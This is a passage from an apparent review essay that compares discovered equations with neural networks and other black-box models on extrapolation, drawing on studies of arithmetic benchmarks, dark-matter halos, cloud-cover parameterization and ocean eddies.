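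Cheng and colleagues trained each method on 102 rows and tested it on 26 others. For the in-domain test, they chose the 26 at random. For the out-of-domain test, they held out the rows with the largest answers, so 96% of the correct answers were larger than any in the training data. This test mainly involves extrapolation in the output, because in 82% of the held-out rows each of the problem's own quantities stayed within its training range.

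They counted an answer as exact if it was right after rounding to a whole number. This is much stricter than $R^2$. If the answers have a standard deviation of 100, a model that is always too high by one has an $R^2$ of 0.9999 and no exact answers. The results on the school problems were:

| Method | Exact, in-domain | Exact, out-of-domain | Median $R^2$, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
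| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabM, a recent neural network | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| XGBoost, a boosted-tree program | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |

On random rows TabPFN had a median $R^2$ of 0.999, so its in-domain predictions were excellent for most purposes. Out-of-domain it followed the trend but usually missed the exact answer, and more data of the same kind did not make up for the lack of the right functional form. Giving it 16 times as many rows raised its share of exact answers from 39.5% to 62.0% in-domain, but only from 7.8% to 8.2% out-of-domain.

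The quadratic polynomial's typical out-of-domain $R^2$ was well above TabPFN's, because many school problems involve only sums and products of two quantities. Its form was not found by searching for the right formula, so a model can evidently extrapolate well just because its form happens to suit the problem.

Of these comparisons, this one favours equations most clearly, but the conditions were nearly ideal for them. An exact rule generated every table, most of the rules were short, and the data had no noise. PySR also received only the quantities in the problem, while the black-box models received an average of 45 columns, including extra ones such as whether a number was odd or even. Those columns may have made their predictions worse. The black-box models used fixed settings, though tuning could not have enabled the boosted trees to predict an answer larger than the largest one they trained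 on.

The advantage largely disappeared on the competition problems, whose rules are harder to write as a short formula. On the 13 problems that Cheng and colleagues could score reliably, PySR got 15.7% of the out-of-domain answers exactly right, compared with 10.4% for repeating the largest answer in the training data.

These newer results strengthen the case for equations where a short exact rule exists, but they do not show how equations compare with the best black-box models on noisy measurements from regions the training data does not cover. Nobody seems to have repeated the held-out cluster test with tuned boosted trees or a pre-trained model such as TabPFN, though this would take little work because Muckley and colleagues published their data and code.

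## Tests in cosmology, ocean and climate modelling

Cosmologists and climate scientists have compared equations with neural networks on problems from their own research, testing the models on denser regions of space, other weather records or finer grids than those used to fit them. There are only a few such tests, but the researchers know these systems well enough to partly explain why a model succeeded or failed, which an average over a hundred benchmark data sets cannot do.

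### Distilling a formula for dark matter

In simulations of the universe, dark matter gathers into clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict how dense the matter around each halo is from the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours. They expressed the density as the overdensity,

$$\delta = \frac{\rho - \bar\rho}{\bar\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the density in a region around the halo and $\bar\rho$ is the average. Where $\delta = 1$, matter is twice as dense as average.

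They took one simulation with 215,854 halos and linked every pair less than about 150 million light years apart, which gave about 30 million links. Searching directly for a formula with so many inputs would not have been feasible, so they first trained a neural network and then looked for formulas to describe its parts.

The network was a graph network with two main parts, each a small neural network of its own. The first part takes a pair of linked halos and produces a "message" of 100 numbers. The model adds up all the messages that arrive at a halo, and the second part turns the total and the halo's own properties into a prediction of $\delta$. Distillation then took four steps:

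1. They trained the network with a penalty on the size of the messages, which pushed it to use as few of the 100 numbers as possible. In the end only one of them varied noticeably from pair to pair.
2. They recorded the inputs and outputs of each part on many examples.
3. They ran Eureqa on each part's record separately, and picked the formula with the best score from each Pareto front.
4. They substituted the first formula into the second and refitted all the constants to the original data, because each round of approximation had added errors.

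Splitting the problem greatly reduces the search. If each part has a billion possible formulas, two separate searches cover two billion formulas, while a search for both parts at once covers a billion billion combinations.

Cranmer and colleagues also tested distillation on eight simulations of particles with known forces. When they limited the network's messages to two or three numbers, matching the dimensions of the simulated space, distillation recovered the force law in all eight. It recovered six with the size penalty and none with unrestricted messages. Eureqa alone, applied to the raw data for six particles, returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

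For dark matter, the result was

$$\begin{aligned}\hat\delta_i &= C_1 + \frac{s_i}{C_2 + C_3M_i}, \qquad s_i = \sum_{j\neq i} w(r_{ij})\,(M_j + C_4), \\ w(r) &= \frac{1}{C_5 + (C_6\,r)^{C_7}},\end{aligned}$$

where $M_i$ is the mass of the halo in question, $M_j$ the mass of a neighbour, $r_{ij}$ the distance between them, $w$ the weight that a neighbour gets at a given distance, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. Its mean absolute error was 0.088. A simpler hand-made formula, which adds up the mass within 20 distance units, had an error of 0.121.

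The fitted value of $C_7$ is 20.3, a power so high that a neighbour's weight falls sharply around the distance at which the two terms in the denominator of $w$ are equal. A neighbour at 80% of that distance gets 99% of its full weight, and one at 120% gets about 2%. The new formula therefore adds up the mass inside a sphere with a soft edge, much as the hand-made one does with a hard edge. For the same surroundings, however, a larger value of the halo's own mass $M_i$ lowers the prediction in the new formula and raises it in the old one. Cranmer and colleagues left the interpretation of most of the differences between the formulas to a later study.

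To test extrapolation, they held out the 20% of halos with $\delta$ above 1, trained a new network on the rest and distilled it into a formula again. The new formula had the same form as the first and nearly the same constants.

| Model | Mean absolute error, training halos | Mean absolute error, hidden denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula distilled from it | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

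The network was more accurate than the formula on the halos it had trained on, but its error more than doubled on the hidden ones, while the formula's rose by only 10%. A likely reason is that, for a halo of a given mass, the formula is a straight line in $s_i$, so predictions for denser regions only require extending that line. Adding up nearby mass is also close to measuring local density, so the formula probably has roughly the right structure for dense regions too. The second part of the network could learn other shapes that fitted the sparser regions equally well.

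The result is striking because the formula came from the network it beat. But the test used only one data set, split in one way, and the hidden halos came from the same simulation as the others. Repeating it on other simulations in the same collection, or hiding the heaviest halos instead of the densest regions, would test whether the advantage is general.

### An equation for cloud cover

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide. Most clouds are much smaller, so a model needs a rule that estimates how much of a cell they cover from cell averages such as humidity and temperature. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for such a rule in the output of a simulation with a 2.5-kilometre grid, fine enough to simulate storms directly. They averaged the output over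 cells about 80 kilometres wide and trained models to predict each cell's cloud cover.

To choose inputs, the researchers started with none and repeatedly added whichever of 24 candidates most improved a neural network. The first five added were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change in relative humidity with height. PySR then searched for equations using these five inputs. Together, PySR and a second program, GP-GOMEA, found about 600 equations. The researchers selected those that had an $R^2$ above 0.9, looked interpretable and met most of a list of physical constraints.

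The equation they preferred has 11 free parameters and a mean squared error of 104 squared percentage points of cloud cover, so it is typically off by about 10 points. A network with all 24 inputs had a mean squared error of 31 and was typically off by about 5.5 points. The abstract calls the equation's performance comparable to that of neural networks, which is generous, since even a network with four inputs was slightly more accurate than the equation, which uses five.

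Grundner and colleagues then tested the models on ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a forecasting model. Clouds in ERA5 differ from those in the simulation, and the largest amounts of cloud ice are twice as high. Without retuning, every model did badly, with an $R^2$ below 0.15. The networks were still more accurate than the polynomials, with squared errors of about 300 compared with about 1,375.

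Next, they retuned each model on a sample of the reanalysis and tested it on the whole. The smallest sample was one column of air at one moment, which contains 27 cells stacked on top of each other. The largest was 100 columns at every available moment. The table gives squared errors, some of them worked out from the $R^2$ values and differences in the paper:

| Model | Simulation | Reanalysis, one column at one moment | Reanalysis, largest sample |
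|---|---|---|---|
| PySR equation, 11 parameters | 104 | 148 | 62 |
| PySR equation, 10 parameters | 107 | 217 | 65 |
| Network, 5 inputs | about 66 | 200 | 29 |

With the smallest sample, the 11-parameter equation beat every other model. With 32 moments from the same column, networks with five and six inputs were already ahead of it by about 35. Those 32 moments cover four days, sampled every three hours on the first day of each quarter, though Grundner and colleagues describe them as a year of data. With the largest sample, the models ranked in the same order as on the simulation data.

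With a few days' data from one place for retuning, the equation no longer has the "superior transferability" claimed in the abstract. The claim holds only when there is almost no data. Scientists rarely have so little data about the atmosphere, though in other fields they may have only a handful of measurements.

The advantage did not extend to equations in general either, so having few parameters was evidently not enough to produce it. The 10-parameter equation was almost as accurate on the simulation data, but it performed worse than the small networks even with the smallest sample. The GP-GOMEA equation was one of the few models that did not improve much when given data from one column, and its error depended heavily on which column was used.

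The retuning method may also have put the networks at a disadvantage, because it readjusted all their weights on those 27 cells. When Grundner and colleagues fitted the equation to the reanalysis, its constants for cloud water and cloud ice both became about six times larger, so much of the adjustment was a change of scale in two inputs. Freezing a network's weights and fitting two numbers to rescale its water and ice inputs would give it the same flexibility. Grundner and colleagues did not test this, and it might have removed much of the equation's advantage.

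They also applied the models, without retuning, to the original simulation on finer grids of 40 and 20 kilometres. All of them became more accurate, probably because averages over a smaller cell are more informative about its clouds. At 20 kilometres, the 11-parameter equation and a network with six inputs performed best. The network with 24 inputs did worse, perhaps because many of its inputs were vertical derivatives and the vertical grid had also changed. On this test, having fewer inputs seems to have helped more than using an equation instead of a network.

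### Reading the cloud equation

Because the model is an equation, Grundner and colleagues could examine what each term does. In physical units it has ten constants:

$$\begin{aligned} f = {} & a_1 + a_2h + a_3\tau + \tfrac12a_4h^2 + \tfrac12a_5\tau^2h \\ & + a_6^3\left(g + \tfrac32a_7\right)g^2 - \frac{1}{q_c/a_8 + q_i/a_9 + \epsilon}.\end{aligned}$$

Here $h$ and $\tau$ are the relative humidity and temperature minus their averages (60% and −16°C), $g$ is the change in relative humidity per unit of height, and $q_c$ and $q_i$ are the amounts of cloud water and ice. The result is the fraction of the cell under cloud, which the model limits to between 0 and 1 and sets to zero if the cell has neither cloud water nor ice.

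The last term reduces cloud cover where there is little water or ice. It is −0.94 with neither, −0.52 with one milligram of water per kilogram of air, and −0.23 with one milligram of ice per kilogram. Ice therefore has a larger effect than the same mass of water. Grundner and colleagues attribute this to ice clouds forming mostly high up, where rising air spreads out and carries the cloud with it.

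The term in $g$ is more surprising. It peaks where relative humidity falls by 20 percentage points per 100 metres of height, where it adds 80 percentage points to cloud cover. Grundner and colleagues removed the term, looked at where the errors grew, and found that it mainly detects stratocumulus over the ocean. These thin sheets of cloud lie beneath warmer, drier air, and coarse climate models are known to underestimate them. The term therefore has a physical interpretation, although nobody built stratocumulus into the PySR search.

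A reader can also find a fault in the same term from the formula. If humidity falls by more than 30 points per 100 metres, the term becomes negative, and at 40 points it is −3.2, which removes any cloud. Grundner and colleagues say this is unlikely to have a physical cause, but that such steep drops are extremely rare. They could also omit the term for the reanalysis without losing accuracy, so the equation's most interesting feature did not contribute to its success there.

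One of their constraints was that cloud cover should never fall as humidity rises. The equation broke this rule in dry air. To find out where, they set its derivative with respect to humidity to zero:

$$a_2 + a_4h + \tfrac12a_5\tau^2 = 0.$$

At the average temperature, the limit is a relative humidity of about 32%, below which the equation would have given drier air more cloud. The researchers fixed this by treating any lower humidity as if it were at the limit, which affected about 1% of the data and did not reduce accuracy. The network with 24 inputs broke the same rule above 95% humidity, and they considered it difficult to fix in a similar way. This is good evidence that people can check and repair an equation, but it doesn't show that the equation predicts better.

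In some conditions, the equation still violates another constraint, that cloud cover should not rise with temperature. Its slope with respect to temperature is $a_3 + a_5\tau h$. At 27°C and 90% humidity, this is about +0.002, so each degree of warming adds 0.2 percentage points of cloud cover. This may not be a mistake, because cloud cover also rose with temperature in about a fifth of the groups of similar cells checked in the simulation. But it matters to anyone who wants to use the equation for a warmer climate.

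### The equation inside a climate model

A cloud-cover rule that works on stored data can fail inside a running climate model. The clouds it predicts change how much sunlight reaches the ground, which changes the temperature and humidity, and these feed back into the rule. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, tested the equation in ICON, a global climate model whose existing cloud-cover rule relies almost entirely on relative humidity.

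With its original constants, the equation produced far too much cloud cover and cloud water. An optimiser adjusted 24 constants, ten in the equation and 14 in other parts of ICON, until global averages such as rainfall and outgoing radiation came close to observations. To save computing time, it started with hundreds of two-day simulations, then moved on to runs of a week, a month and a year. ICON with its old rule went through the same tuning, which makes the comparison much fairer.

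In simulations of the 20 years from 1979, the typical error in a map of average cloud cover was 9.9 percentage points with the equation and 11.7 with the old rule, a reduction of about 15%. The error fell by 76% over the Southern Ocean and by 20% to 53% off five subtropical coasts where stratocumulus is common. The result for one of these coasts, in the southeast Pacific, partly reflects the tuning, which targeted the observed cloud cover there. The improvement over the Southern Ocean is more impressive because the tuning had no separate target for that region.

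The equation made some results worse. ICON already had too much cloud over Canada and Greenland, and the equation added more. It also slightly increased the error in atmospheric water vapour. One of the main reasons to care about cloud cover is that clouds reflect sunlight, but the equation hardly changed the error in reflected sunlight.

Grundner and colleagues tested the model's response to a warmer climate by raising the sea surface temperature by 4°C everywhere and running the model for another 20 years. Total cloud cover fell by 1.65%, cloud tops rose, and low clouds became rarer outside the polar regions. Climate scientists expect all these changes. The tuned constants also improve the equation's response at 27°C and 90% humidity, where it now predicts less cloud as the air warms, while the 2023 version predicted slightly more.

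The study shows that an equation from symbolic regression can improve a real climate model, and that the model still responds plausibly when the oceans warm. A plausible response is weaker evidence than an accurate one, but nobody has measurements of a world 4°C warmer to check accuracy against. The equation could instead be tested against a storm-resolving simulation with the same warming. The study also did not run a neural network in ICON, so it cannot show that a network would have done worse.

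### Ocean eddies

Ocean models have a similar problem with eddies, swirls of water 10 to 100 kilometres across that carry heat and carbon and help to drive the larger currents. Many climate models have grid cells too large to represent them properly. Zanna and Bolton, in *Data‐Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures* (2020), simulated an ocean basin on a grid of under four kilometres and averaged the flow over cells of 30 kilometres. They then calculated the force that the eddies removed by the averaging exerted on the averaged flow, and looked for an equation that predicts this force from the averaged flow alone.

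They used sparse regression, with a library that contained only terms that conserve momentum across the whole basin. One term for each direction captured about 20% of the variation in the force, and three captured just over half. Six more would have raised this to about 80%, but would have made the equation much longer. The coefficients of the short version were similar enough for a single constant to replace all six:

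$$\mathbf S \approx \kappa\,\nabla\cdot\begin{pmatrix}\zeta^2-\zeta D & \zeta\tilde D\\ \zeta\tilde D & \zeta^2+\zeta D\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\mathbf S$ is the missing force per unit mass, $\zeta$ measures how fast the water spins, and $D$ and $\tilde D$ measure how the flow shears and stretches it. The symbol $\nabla\cdot$ means that the force depends on how the quantities in the table change from place to place.

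When Zanna and Bolton repeated the search on an ocean with 15 layers, they found the same three terms for each direction, which suggests that the form captures something real about eddies. But the constant needed retuning, from about $-4.9\times10^8$ square metres in the single-layer ocean to $-8.7\times10^8$ in the 15-layer one, although the cells were the same size in both.

They also trained a black-box model, a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small calculation at every point of a map, and built the same conservation law into it. They then tested both models in a simple ocean model with 30-kilometre cells, using the type of ocean they had been trained on. Both made the ocean model's flow more realistic, but the network was more stable and came closer to the high-resolution simulation.

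A follow-up study used a simplified two-layer ocean, which can produce either round eddies or long jets, to test whether models trained on one type of flow worked on the other. The neural networks generalised poorly. According to Grundner and colleagues, symbolic regression found an equation that performed about as well as the networks on several measures and generalised better. They also note that the researchers had to choose terms partly by hand, and that the equation needs high-order derivatives, which might be impractical to calculate in a full climate model.

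These results also depend on how researchers prepare their data. Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling*, note that there is more than one way to average a fine simulation onto a coarse grid. Different methods give different values for the missing force, so a model can fit its training data well and still be poorly suited to a particular ocean model.

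### A neural network with the right units

The network's poor performance in new conditions may be due more to how its designers presented the data than to neural networks in general. Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2025) tested this in *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models* by building physical units into a network.

The network's inputs are the spin, shear and stretching of the water at nine neighbouring points, 27 numbers in all. Each is a change of velocity over distance, so its unit is 1/s. The output is a flux of momentum, in m²/s². The only way to get from the first unit to the second is to square the inputs and multiply by an area, and the natural area is that of a grid cell. Perezhogin and colleagues therefore wrote the model as

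$$\hat{\mathbf T} = \Delta^2\,\lVert\mathbf X\rVert^2\;\text{ANN}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf X}{\lVert\mathbf X\rVert}\right),$$

where $\mathbf X$ is the list of 27 inputs, $\lVert\mathbf X\rVert$ its overall size, $\Delta$ the width of a cell, and ANN the neural network. The network sees only the pattern of the flow, with every input between −1 and 1. The factors in front of it set the strength of the result. If the cells are half as wide and the inputs stay the same, the predicted flux is automatically a quarter as large.

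For comparison, they trained an ordinary network that received the same inputs and the cell width, each divided by a fixed number. Both networks learned from data at one depth, 5 metres, on a grid with cells 0.9 degrees wide. The researchers then tested them on a finer grid of 0.4 degrees:

| Network | $R^2$, familiar grid | $R^2$, finer grid | Correlation, finer grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | −2.71 | 0.85 |
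| With physical scaling | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

In-domain scores did not show the difference. On the finer grid, the ordinary network still predicted quite well where the eddies would push hardest (correlation 0.85), but it made the forces much too strong. The scaling corrected this without retraining. It also helped on coarser grids and in deep water, where the flow changes much more gently than near the surface. The ordinary network could do well in these conditions only if its training data included them.

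This is strong evidence that a black-box model can extrapolate well when its designers supply the right structure. The scaled network is no easier to read than the ordinary one, but like a good equation, it has a form that remains valid when the cell size changes. It is even closer to the equation that Zanna and Bolton found, which also multiplies an area by products of two velocity gradients. Perezhogin and colleagues show that this equation is a special case of their scaled form. When they gave a network the inputs from a single point instead of nine, its predictions correlated highly with those of the equation. Information from neighbouring points gave the larger network an advantage over the short equation.

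They also put a smaller version of the scaled network into two ocean models with cells a quarter of a degree wide: an idealised basin and a global ocean with sea ice. The same network worked in both, with minor changes to keep the simulations stable. In the idealised basin, it changed the energy of the flow much as a finer grid would. In the global model, it performed about as well as an existing scheme that physicists had designed by hand.

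Although both schemes improved the eddies, they moved the global model's average ocean temperature, flow through the Drake Passage south of Chile and Atlantic overturning circulation further from observations. Perezhogin and colleagues suggest that errors elsewhere in the model had cancelled some of the error from the missing eddies, and that the whole model may need retuning, as ICON did with its new cloud equation.

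The test on finer grids did not include an equation. One could run the equation from Zanna and Bolton on the same data, with $\kappa$ proportional to cell area. It would probably be less accurate than the scaled network on the familiar grid because it uses less information. But it should lose little accuracy on the finer grid, since its strength would adjust to cell size in the same way.
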